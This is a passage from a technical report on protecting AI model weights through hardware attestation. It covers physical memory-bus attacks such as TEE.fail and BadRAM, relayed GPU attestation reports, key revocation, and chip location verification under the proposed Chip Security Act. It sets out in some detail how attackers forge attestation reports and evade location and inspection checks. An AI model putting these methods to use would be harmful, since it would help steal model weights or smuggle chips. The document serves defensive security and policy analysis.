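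NVIDIA certifies its devices' keys, signs and publishes the manifests of measurements that the devices should report, operates the revocation service and offers the verification service. Someone with enough access inside the company could release malicious firmware with a matching manifest, and the firmware would pass every check described above. Firmware that NVIDIA signed under pressure from a government would also pass.

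Running the verifier locally removes only part of this dependence. Intel's local option still gets its manifests and revocation information from NVIDIA. The check no longer needs NVIDIA's verification service, so the buyer has some protection from outages, but not from a falsified manifest.

Buyers are more likely to detect a bad manifest if they keep a copy of every manifest they approve and investigate when NVIDIA changes the values for an existing version. Independent firmware reviews, such as those under S.A.F.E., check the code behind a hash. Apple's requirement for roots of trust from two vendors is a stronger safeguard, but few buyers can redesign their servers to meet it.

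The factory is another weak point. Birkholz and colleagues explain that if the factory generates a device's key and copies it onto the chip, someone could steal the key on the way. Generating the key inside the chip avoids this, but the factory still has to certify the right public key. An attacker who can insert their own public key into that process gets a genuine certificate for a key they control. Palmer and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that the factory's network is fully compromised, and auditing how many certificates the factory signs.

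A buyer can issue certificates too. BlueField-3 has space for the buyer's own certificate chain alongside NVIDIA's. After inspecting a card, the buyer can certify its key and configure the verifier to accept only cards with that certificate. This excludes genuine cards that belong to other people, but it does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the card when the buyer certified it.

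NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* gives reference values only for measurements that are the same on every machine and in every configuration, so the buyer has to record the rest. NVIDIA's GPU manifests follow an older format for software identification tags, while its network products use CoRIM, a newer format that was still an IETF draft in 2026. A buyer who writes a verifier for the whole server may have to support both.

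### Devices without a root of trust

Some devices have no root of trust, so the firmware being checked has to report on itself. Adding a signature doesn't help if that firmware can use the signing key, because altered firmware can then sign the hash of the original. Older drives, power supplies and cooling controllers may have this problem.

A separate root-of-trust chip can verify a device's firmware if the chip reads the device's flash memory directly, as NVIDIA's switch does for its BMC. Otherwise, the buyer has to check the firmware by hand, replace the device, or assume that it is compromised and limit the damage. Encrypting data before it reaches a drive protects it well against theft. A compromised power-shelf controller could still shut down a rack, so it needs tight limits on who can send it commands or update it.

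The verifier should label such devices "unverified" rather than leave them out of its results. Otherwise, staff may see 279 passes and assume the whole rack is sound.

### Attesting once or repeatedly

An attestation at admission shows what state a server was in when it joined the network, but someone could restart it with different firmware an hour later. Palmer and colleagues allow attestation at any point in a server's life, including periodically while it is in use.

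A fresh nonce proves that the device signed the report recently, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the measurements inside may be much older. A device that measures its firmware at start-up can sign the same values every hour for a month. Hourly checks would catch a restart with different firmware, a swapped GPU or a newly revoked certificate, but not an attacker who exploits a flaw in approved firmware while it is running, because the recorded measurements stay the same.

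The buyer also has to decide how long a result remains valid. Birkholz and colleagues describe two models. In the passport model, a device keeps its result and shows it to several relying parties. If the result lasts 24 hours and someone alters the device a minute after it passes, the device could keep its access for almost a day. In the background-check model, the relying party sends the evidence to a verifier each time, so the result is fresher but the verifier handles more requests. Checking 10,000 eight-GPU servers hourly would mean about three requests a second.

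When a verification service is unavailable, operators must decide whether to keep trusting servers they cannot check. Intel's service, for example, issues no combined result if it relies on NVIDIA's verifier and that verifier is unavailable. If every server lost its keys as soon as a check failed to complete, an attacker could stop a data centre by blocking one online service. A reasonable rule is to let running servers continue for a few hours but admit no new servers and release no new keys.

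Every restart, firmware update, repair and request for the key to the model weights should trigger a check, regardless of the schedule. A change of mode should trigger one too. If an operator attests a GPU with confidential mode on and then resets it with the mode off to speed up training, the earlier report no longer describes the GPU's state.

Scheduled restarts can also limit attacks on running firmware, because a restart removes malicious code that exists only in memory. Malware might try to block the restart, so Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer that forces one unless it regularly receives a fresh, favourable attestation result. Restarting thousands of GPUs during a training run is expensive, so most operators would probably restart them between runs.

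## What attestation is worth when an attacker can touch the machine

An attestation proves nothing once someone else has the device's signing key. In October 2025, researchers published a way to take such a key from a fully updated Intel server by watching the connection between its processor and its memory. No firmware update can remove the weakness they used.

### How encrypted memory leaks secrets

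Server memory comes in modules that plug into the motherboard, so anyone who opens the case can tap the connection. A TEE therefore encrypts data before it leaves the CPU. On current server CPUs, writing the same data to the same address with the same key always produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this repetition a major root cause of the recent attacks.

Suppose a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address. An observer can't decrypt the answer, but can see that only two ciphertexts ever appear there. If they learn which one means "yes", perhaps from a case where they knew the answer, they can read every later answer.

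Signing keys can leak in a similar way. To sign a message, many programs choose a secret random number, split it into small pieces and use each piece to pick an entry from a short table. An attacker who can recognise the ciphertext of each entry learns the number piece by piece, and can then calculate the private key from the number and the signature.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that protects individual programs, once had a better design on PCs. It encrypted memory using a value that changed with every write, so the same data looked different each time. Intel gave this up on servers to encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*.

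### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues built an interposer that reads traffic to DDR5 memory, the type used in current servers. It cost less than $1,000, using parts from second-hand markets, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They also needed administrator control of the server's operating system, which anyone left alone with a server can usually get by booting their own operating system.

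The team observed a single signing operation on a server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon CPU and extracted the key that certifies the server's report-signing keys. The server had all of Intel's security updates and the highest trust status, "UpToDate". With the extracted key, the team could forge reports on any computer, and verifiers would accept them as "UpToDate" even though no TEE was running. An AI developer's key server that relied on such a report would send the attacker the decryption key for the model weights.

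The equipment is within the $10,000 budget of an OC2 attacker (a single capable professional) on RAND's scale. A team of specialists devised the attack, but repeating a published attack is easier.

The team also attacked AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects confidential VMs, on Zen 5 server processors. Their Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the host's software from reading a VM's encrypted memory, but it doesn't protect against a device on the memory connection. The team recovered signing keys from a standard cryptographic library inside a VM.

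Protecting only Intel's attestation key would not solve the problem. The team took another key directly from a program on Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes share one master key, and used it to obtain the master key. An AI developer who gives every server the same long-lived key takes the same risk, because an attacker can target whichever server is easiest to reach.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of TEE.fail outside the laboratory. A stolen key leaves few traces, though, so this is weak evidence that nobody has used the attack.

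### BadRAM, WireTap and Battering RAM

The small chip that stores a memory module's serial number also reports the module's size to the server. BadRAM changes the reported size, so the module appears twice as large as it is. Two addresses then lead to the same physical location, and an attacker can use one to overwrite protected data stored under the other. The equipment costs $10, according to SecurityWeek. Supermicro notes that the researchers believe the attack could work without physical access if the module's maker left the chip unlocked. Someone could also alter modules before delivery, and the serial numbers would still match the platform certificate.

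AMD's fix checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* describes a flag in the attestation report that confirms the check found none. Buyers should configure their verifiers to require this flag and order memory modules that lock the chip.

Battering RAM uses an interposer to create the same kind of duplicate address. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that a low-cost interposer for DDR4, the previous generation of memory, evades checks that run only at start-up. WireTap is the earlier DDR4 version of TEE.fail, by much of the same team.

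| Attack | Memory | Access and equipment | Products affected | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5 | Access to a module's information chip, about $10 | AMD SEV-SNP on third- and fourth-generation EPYC | Firmware fix and a flag in the attestation report |
| WireTap, autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Interposer that reads traffic, about $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Out of scope, no CVE number |
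| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Interposer that redirects addresses, under $50 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope, but a memory integrity mode on newer CPUs helps |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Interposer that reads traffic, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

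The costs for WireTap and Battering RAM come from The Hacker News (2025). None of the figures includes the server.

### Attacks and fixes from 2026

Two attacks published in 2026 don't require anyone to open the server. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* demonstrated a software-only attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors. It runs code on the processor's built-in security controller, then reads out the secret seed from which AMD derives a separate attestation key for each firmware version. An attacker with the seed could sign reports for the newest version while the server runs an old one. AMD uses a different certificate chain for each processor generation, so a buyer can configure the verifier to reject the third generation.

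The TDXRay attack, from April, lets a malicious cloud host infer data inside an Intel confidential VM from how the VM uses shared parts of the processor, such as its cache. Intel responds in *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can prevent this by writing software whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. That is standard practice for cryptographic code but much harder for a whole AI system.

Neither Intel nor AMD has announced a hardware fix for TEE.fail. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption engine of existing CPUs through microcode, and Sakurai considered it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for robust hardware fixes. Intel has instead worked on a way for owners to vouch for their machines. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs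 to a named owner.

### Borrowed GPU reports

TEE.fail also exposed a weakness in GPU attestation that has nothing to do with memory encryption. An NVIDIA GPU's report identifies the GPU, but not the CPU or VM that presents it. Chuang and colleagues could therefore present a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. In outline, the deception works like this:

1. The customer's software sends a nonce and asks for proof that the VM and its GPU are protected.
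2. The attacker's computer, which has no TEE running, forges the CPU's report with the stolen Intel key.
3. The attacker passes the nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere, which signs a valid report.
4. The customer receives two reports that pass every check and sends the data to the attacker's computer.

In a demonstration, a tool for running programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

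The encrypted connection between the confidential VM and its GPU normally prevents such a substitution. That protection depends on a trustworthy driver inside the VM, and an attacker who can forge CPU reports can falsely claim that the VM is running one. The PAL\*M prototype includes the GPU's result in the CPU's signed report, which stops a dishonest host from swapping GPUs but doesn't stop an attacker who can sign any CPU report they like.

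NVIDIA does not appear to have fixed this for its Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers told NVIDIA about the attack in June 2025 and that the company was preparing a public statement. A year later, two NVIDIA engineers still named relay attacks among the problems of attesting a Vera Rubin rack.

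Owners can do more than tenants here. Their as-built records show which GPUs belong with which CPU, so the verifier can reject any other combination. An attacker would then need both a particular server's stolen key and access to that server's GPUs.

### What the vendors promise

Intel (2025) says that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel points out that it stated these limits in 2021, and it declined to assign CVE numbers to WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends this position to DDR5. AMD says it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

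Chuang and colleagues reply that this threat model doesn't match how customers use the products. Vendors design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, while many customers choose a TEE because they don't want to trust the operator. One example is BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. The team showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

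Intel and AMD said in advance that their protections exclude physical attacks, so they haven't broken a written promise. But an operator always has physical access to its own servers, so the exclusion leaves out the attacker many customers worry about most. "Protected even from the operator" is accurate only if the operator never opens the case. Buyers should look for this exclusion in the technical documents before they pay extra for confidential computing and accept slower training.

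### Who is still protected

Physical attacks reduce the value of attestation least for an owner that checks machines in its own guarded building. The owner uses attestation mainly to find altered firmware and keep out unknown machines, and a remote intruder can't fit an interposer. An insider who can open a server remains a threat, so the owner still needs guards, locked racks and supervised repairs.

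A tenant of a large cloud still gets good protection from other tenants, and reasonable protection from intruders who take over the host's software, except against attacks like those of 2026. The tenant depends on the cloud company's guards and procedures for protection from a dishonest technician. Attestation offers little protection against the company itself, or against a government that can order it to tap a server.

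A tenant can be deceived even if the cloud company is honest. An attacker who redirects the tenant's connection could answer with a forged report from a server they physically control. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel CPU would accept the forged report, so the tenant also has to check that the CPU belongs to the cloud company.

A tenant who doesn't know who holds the machine, for example on a marketplace for spare GPU time, should treat a passing attestation report as almost no evidence that the host is honest. The host has unlimited time alone with the server, and the tools for a physical attack are cheap. Developers should not rely on attestation to protect valuable weights on such a machine.

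### Keys stolen before delivery

The attacks also matter to owners, because someone could intercept a server in transit, extract its key, remove the interposer and reseal the crate. Unlike an implant, this would not show up on an X-ray or firmware check, because the parts and firmware are genuine and unaltered. Only a damaged seal or an unexplained delay might reveal the theft.

In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's support forum, Elod notes that a thief could steal a CPU's private PCK months or years before the CPU is installed, for instance if it was bought second-hand, and use the key later. Elod asks how owners can replace a stolen key and how long that takes. Nobody had replied by November 2025.

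Sakurai suggests that when owners deploy a server, they reset any data that could later help someone forge its reports, for example with SGX Factory Reset. Buyers should ask Intel to confirm in writing whether a reset makes verifiers reject reports signed with the old key.

Owners can also require a second proof that the thief doesn't have. After inspecting a server, the buyer issues an admission certificate for a key inside the server's TPM. The TPM is a separate chip, so an interposer on the main memory would not capture that key. If the key server requires both proofs and is reachable only from inside the building, a stolen Intel key is of little use to an outsider.

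### Better memory encryption

The most direct remedy is to bring back encryption that changes with every write. This requires the CPU to store a counter or similar value for each block of memory. With an eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes, a server with 1 TB of memory would need 128 GB of it for counters. The CPU would also have to fetch and check the counters, and protect them from attackers trying to restore old values. Chuang and colleagues call for research into doing this at server scale. Sakurai notes that Intel discontinued the PC version partly because of its performance.

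Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 processors with performance cores offer a lower-overhead option called cryptographic integrity mode. The CPU stores a check value with the data and can detect changes made without the key. Intel recommends the mode against attacks that rely on duplicate addresses, such as Battering RAM.

The memory-integrity mode does not stop TEE.fail, because an interposer that only reads memory makes no change for the mode to detect. A check value without a counter also can't reveal that someone has restored old data along with its old check value. Owners of CPUs with this mode should probably still turn it on, after measuring its effect on their workload, but it is not a reason to trust an unknown host.

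### Keeping the CPU out of the data path

All four attacks target the CPU's plug-in memory. They threaten AI workloads because current accelerators rely on the CPU's TEE and the key server relies on the CPU's report. An accelerator that protected its own data would not need the CPU's TEE or report.

Thiergart and colleagues want data to arrive at the accelerator already encrypted, with only the accelerator able to decrypt it. The accelerator would then encrypt the results before the host could read them. An interposer on the CPU's memory would capture only data encrypted with a key the CPU never had, and an attacker could not unlock the weights with a forged Intel report. The idea is technically plausible because Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design they cite, leaves the CPU out of the trusted part of the system.

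An attacker would then have to target the accelerator itself. Its main memory usually sits in the same package as the chip, which makes the connection between them far harder to tap than a memory slot. The most capable states might still be able to tap it.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

An accelerator must decrypt data to compute with it, so at some point the weights exist unencrypted inside the chip. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, including the compute cores and memory as well as the root of trust. They leave the choice of mechanism to each organisation.

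Some hardware security modules surround their circuits with a mesh of fine wires and erase their keys if someone breaks it. An AI server is much harder to wrap in a mesh because it gives off a lot of heat, coolant hoses and cables pass through its case, and technicians have to open it for repairs. A switch that detects an open lid, like the one in Apple's servers, is more practical. The server could erase its keys and weights when the lid opens, although a careful attacker might cut through another side of the case.

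False alarms limit how drastic the response to suspected tampering can be. If 0.1% of 10,000 servers had a false alarm each month, ten servers a month would erase their data. That is tolerable if each loses only temporary keys and can rejoin the network after an inspection, though even one failure may interrupt a training run that spans thousands of GPUs. If a loose lid triggered the erasure of an accelerator's permanent identity key, an expensive part could become useless, so operators should reserve that response for much stronger evidence, such as a broken tamper-detection mesh.

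Owners can get some of the benefit now without new hardware. Fitting an interposer means removing a memory module, which normally requires switching the server off. If a server that holds weights shuts down without explanation, the key server should withhold new keys from it until two people have checked its memory slots.

### Revoking a stolen key

A vendor can revoke the certificate of a CPU whose key someone has stolen, but the owner first has to discover the theft, and forged reports look exactly like real ones. Sakurai adds that reporting a compromised machine to the vendor and waiting for the revocation to take effect can be slow. Revocation also blocks only that CPU, so an attacker with a second one can repeat the attack.

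Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, lets owners act without the vendor by signing a certificate for each CPU's permanent identifier. The verifier accepts only CPUs with such a certificate. A thief who steals a CPU's key can forge a report's contents but not the identifier, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that CPU. The verifier therefore rejects reports signed with keys from the attacker's own servers, and the owner can revoke a certificate as soon as it suspects a machine. In tests on Intel systems, the extra check added about five milliseconds to each verification.

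The proposal's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the owner's machines, including through the supply chain, so it would not catch a key stolen from a listed server in transit. If verifiers see the same CPU identifier at two network addresses at once, or in a report sent while its server is switched off, someone else probably has the CPU's key. The owner should then revoke the CPU's certificate, replace every secret that the key server released to that identifier, and inspect the other servers from the same shipment.

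## Checking where the hardware is

An attestation report identifies a device and its firmware but contains no evidence of the device's location. As Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a server would sign the same report in a guarded data centre or in someone's garage, so a remote customer cannot tell where it is.

A tenant worried about TEE.fail may trust a large cloud company's buildings but not a stranger's, so it may want to know where its hardware is. A company that exports accelerators under a licence has to know whether they are still where the licence allows, and the government that issued the licence wants to check too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also mentions cloud users who must obey laws on where they can process data. Owners also want to notice theft, and Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres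 for this reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

### Timing a signed reply

The main technical proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

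maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the signal took at most 1 millisecond each way. Light covers about 300 km in that time, so the chip is within about 300 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 200 km. The verifier should use the lower figure only if it knows the signal went through fibre, because a radio link is faster. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, since cables rarely run straight and signing takes time.

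Whoever holds the chip can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, but the verifier can learn very little from a slow one. A regulator would have to make owners show that each chip is close to an approved landmark, and investigate the owners who can't. Honest owners with congested networks will sometimes fail the test, so the verifier should repeat it and use the fastest reply.

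Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could use private high-speed fibre to make a chip seem to be somewhere else if the verifier assumes typical internet speeds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method that makes this kind of assumption. It uses each landmark's past measurements to find the most likely location. Such estimates can be more precise than a limit based on the speed of light when nobody is cheating, but they are much easier for an attacker to distort. Neither method is safe if an intruder controls the landmark.

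### How many landmarks a check needs

One landmark can be enough if the prohibited country is far away. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km from Singapore, can't reply to a landmark in Singapore in less than 13 milliseconds. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. Even a reply within 1 millisecond would only show that the chip is within 150 km of Hanoi, an area that includes a small part of China.

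With several landmarks, the verifier draws a circle around each and looks for the area where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested this on rented GPU servers and checked whether the method would reject 11 false locations for each server.

| Test | Landmarks used | Radius of the smallest circle | False locations rejected |
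|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 |
| Server with a V100 GPU | 167 | 298 km | 11 |
| Server with a B200 GPU | 168 | 79 km | 11 |

The timing in the first test did not rule out Reykjavik as the server's location. More landmarks helped mainly because one of them was likely to be close to the server. The B200's nearest landmark got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, and the overlapping circles placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre.

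The landmarks in the B200 test belonged to RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices. Alpay and Alpay discarded one because its reply time was physically impossible for its registered position. A regulator would need landmarks whose positions it had checked itself. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a landmark network, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. Both amounts are very little for a company of NVIDIA's size.

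*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method relatively imprecise. It can often identify the country a chip is in, but a tenant who trusts only one building needs a landmark inside or next to it. The method can't find a chip stored in a crate or warehouse, because a chip has to be running and connected to reply.

### Fingerprints instead of keys

The timing doesn't prove where the intended chip is if someone has copied its key or another chip answers in its place. A smuggler could leave a small computer with the copied key near the landmark and ship the GPU abroad.

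Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from one GPU to another. Before selling the GPU, the maker runs the program with many starting numbers, called seeds, and records the results. The verifier later sends one of these seeds, compares the new result with the recorded one, and never uses that seed again.

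In a test on 24 H200 GPUs, a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs was right every time. Tee and Happel have not yet tested many more GPUs or checked whether fingerprints stay the same after transport or at different temperatures.

Timing is a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so making the program just 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel an extra 2,900 km each way through fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge that faster computation, for example from overclocking the GPU, could hide a move. For now, the method looks more useful for checking a GPU's identity during an inspection than for measuring its distance.

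Registration would also occupy each GPU for about 12 hours before sale. A daily check for five years needs about 1,800 seeds, and the estimate assumes recording eight runs of each, as in the test.

### Registries of known machines

A tenant can also check whether a server's identifier is on a list of machines in a trusted company's buildings. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses "Proof of Cloud" as a general term for cryptographic proof that a machine is in a data centre run by a known provider.

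Google already offers a simple version of this check. The certificate behind an Intel TDX report contains a number unique to the host machine, and Google has a public registry where anyone can look up whether that number belongs to one of its hosts. Flashbots, a company that builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added this check to its own verification tools. Like TEE Anchor, the check rejects reports signed with keys from an attacker's own servers.

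Intel's ownership endorsements could do the same for any provider. When the provider installs a server, the server generates a new identity, and the provider signs a statement that this identity is part of its inventory. The CPU includes the identity in its attestation reports, so a verifier can check it against the provider's statement.

Neither scheme checks the software that manages the virtual machines on the host. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) for tenants who also need that software checked. It combines the CPU's report with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. Both reports contain measurements of the same virtual machine's start-up, and a mismatch suggests that the reports came from different machines.

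This comparison isn't enough if the tenant rents a whole server from a reseller who controls its software. The reseller could run the virtual machine at home and forward the TPM requests to a genuine server in Google's data centre. To prevent this, DCEA locks the TPM's signing key to the approved host software and includes a hash of the matching public key in the CPU's report. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel CPUs and proved that the design prevents this deception if, among other assumptions, nobody can forge the hardware's signatures. The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker who has a stolen Intel key.

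The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a shared database of machines from several providers. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists the alliance's members, which are mostly blockchain companies and include Flashbots. Another member, zkVerify (2025), describes the first registration ceremony, in which several members together sent random challenges to five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb and compared the results. Five machines are a very small start. These accounts also all come from members with a commercial interest in the scheme.

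All of these registries can go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could remove a listed machine from the building, and that the machine would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or someone updated the list. Short expiry dates would help, as would a timing test from inside the building. Flashbots' *TEE engineering Part 1* suggests having the protected program time an exchange with a server that holds the cloud company's own web key. A fast enough reply would suggest that the program and the server are in the same data centre.

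The registries above also identify the CPU rather than the GPU, so the tenant still has to rule out a borrowed GPU report.

### Certificates without a vendor key

Many rented GPUs, especially consumer models, don't let the tenant request a signed report. In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay proposed a "topology certificate" for these GPUs. The tenant runs an ordinary GPU program that measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the memory. The resulting map of delays serves as the GPU's fingerprint. The certificate contains hashes of the map, the program and the network timings.

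The map can reveal the type of GPU. A B200 has two pieces of silicon, and reading memory attached to the other piece took about 30 clock cycles longer than reading memory attached to the same piece. An older V100 showed no such division. On an RTX 5090, the map barely changed during six hours of heavy use.

The evidence that the map can identify an individual GPU is weaker. The program distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but these are different products with different numbers of processing units. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that two GPUs of the same model would also differ.

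They also argue that the fingerprint prevents a server elsewhere from answering in the GPU's place. Their B200 test doesn't establish this, because the landmarks timed replies from a network port on the server rather than from the GPU. A dishonest host might answer the landmarks from one building and run the GPU program in another. Hashing both results into one certificate shows that nobody changed them afterwards, but they could still have come from different places. Alpay and Alpay limit their claim to cooperative hosts, so the certificate is more useful for catching mistakes than for stopping smugglers.

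| Method | What it links | What the verifier has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reply to a landmark | Chip's key and a maximum distance | Nobody has copied the key, landmarks are honest |
| Google's registry | CPU's identifier and Google's inventory | Google keeps the list accurate and guards its buildings |
| Intel's ownership endorsement | Identity created at installation and a named owner | The owner reports removed machines, the host software is safe |
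| DCEA | CPU's report and a TPM certified by the provider | The provider doesn't tamper physically, nobody can forge signatures |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Machine's identifier and a hosting company | Members check carefully, the machine stays in place |
| Topology certificate | GPU's memory timings and the server's network location | The host cooperates, GPUs of the same model differ |

### Scheduled and unannounced inspections

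An inspector in the building can see things that no registry records, but an owner who knows the date of the visit can prepare for it. Dummy servers have allegedly been used this way.

Suppose an owner secretly sends servers abroad for six months. If inspectors come every January, the owner can bring the servers back by then, and the chance of detection may be close to zero. If inspectors instead make surprise visits at random times, averaging one a year, there is about a 39% chance of at least one visit during those six months. The average number of visits is the same, so the extra deterrence adds little to the cost of inspections.

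Surprise visits are difficult in practice. The owner has to agree to them in advance, and inspectors may need permission from a foreign government. Guards also have to confirm that an unexpected visitor is an inspector. A few hours' notice is a reasonable compromise, since moving thousands of servers takes much longer.

Avellar and Grunewald propose reserving in-person visits for high-risk exports, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has too few staff for routine ones. Video inspections are cheaper, but someone could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. The inspector can make this harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff at the site to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

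Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking the owner to take particular chips, chosen at random by serial number, to a US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours for staff to check. They expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty GPUs, about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs. But if an owner has diverted 2% of 10,000 GPUs, BIS would have to request about 150 to have a 95% chance of asking for a missing one, more than three times the 45 or so that would fail in a year. In NVIDIA's newest racks, the GPUs also share boards with CPUs, so the owner would have to send much more than a single chip. Returned hardware should go through the same checks as a new delivery because it has been out of the owner's control.

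### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where advanced AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists the bill's options as facility inspections, company attestations and location pings, which are signals that reveal a chip's location. A company attestation is a company's own statement about its chips, not a signed report from a device. A July 2025 US House draft describes it as a periodic certification by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary.

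These options differ greatly in strength, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. A company's statement is only as reliable as the company. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. That version gives Commerce a year after enactment to impose the first requirements. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them.

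The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that the private reaction of Nvidia's staff was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

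The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and mentions working prototypes on H100 chips. It objects to trade associations' demand that the technology be validated worldwide before the law takes effect, because this could delay the law indefinitely. The prototypes show that a chip can respond to a ping, but not that the system would work reliably across millions of chips whose owners may be trying to falsify the results. Starting with a few high-risk countries would test its reliability without waiting for worldwide validation.

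Nvidia already has some of the necessary software. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres and could indicate which country they are in. Avellar and Grunewald describe a location check based on reply times to Nvidia's servers, which the company planned to offer first on Blackwell chips. The software is optional. It suits owners who want to find stolen machines, but smugglers will not install it.

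Owners may not want Nvidia or a government to know where their data centres are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private method, in which the chip measures its own distance from a landmark without identifying itself and reports only that it is in a permitted area. The verifier has to trust the chip's measurement and report, so the method needs strong protection against physical tampering. An ordinary timing check reveals the chip's approximate location to whoever runs the landmark, but an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that even this check protects privacy, because the chip sends no customer data.

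The fear of a kill switch comes partly from Foster's plans. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster now plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. The March version of the Chip Security Act calls for a way to detect diverted chips, and detecting them does not require a way to disable them. A remote shutdown mechanism would be a serious risk even for honest owners, because anyone who broke into the licensing system could stop thousands of GPUs at once. Foreign customers might also worry that the US government would use it against them, and Chinese officials have already raised suspicions about Nvidia's chips.

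The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, according to the Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters on 8 December 2026 that a senior House Republican had released the text, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House might vote that week. As of 9 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

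The March version required a rule on reporting failed checks and suspected tampering to BIS, while a June amendment published by the US House of Representatives (2026) said only that the rule "may include" such reporting. Because details like this changed during the negotiations, buyers outside the United States should check the enacted text before agreeing to a tracking method.

Location pings could also conflict with other security measures. Thiergart and colleagues want model weights kept on isolated networks, where a GPU can't answer a landmark on the internet. Opening a connection for the pings would give an intruder a possible way in or out. It would be safer for inspectors to install and seal a landmark inside the isolated network, then check it on unannounced visits.

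## Controlling access and repairs in the data centre

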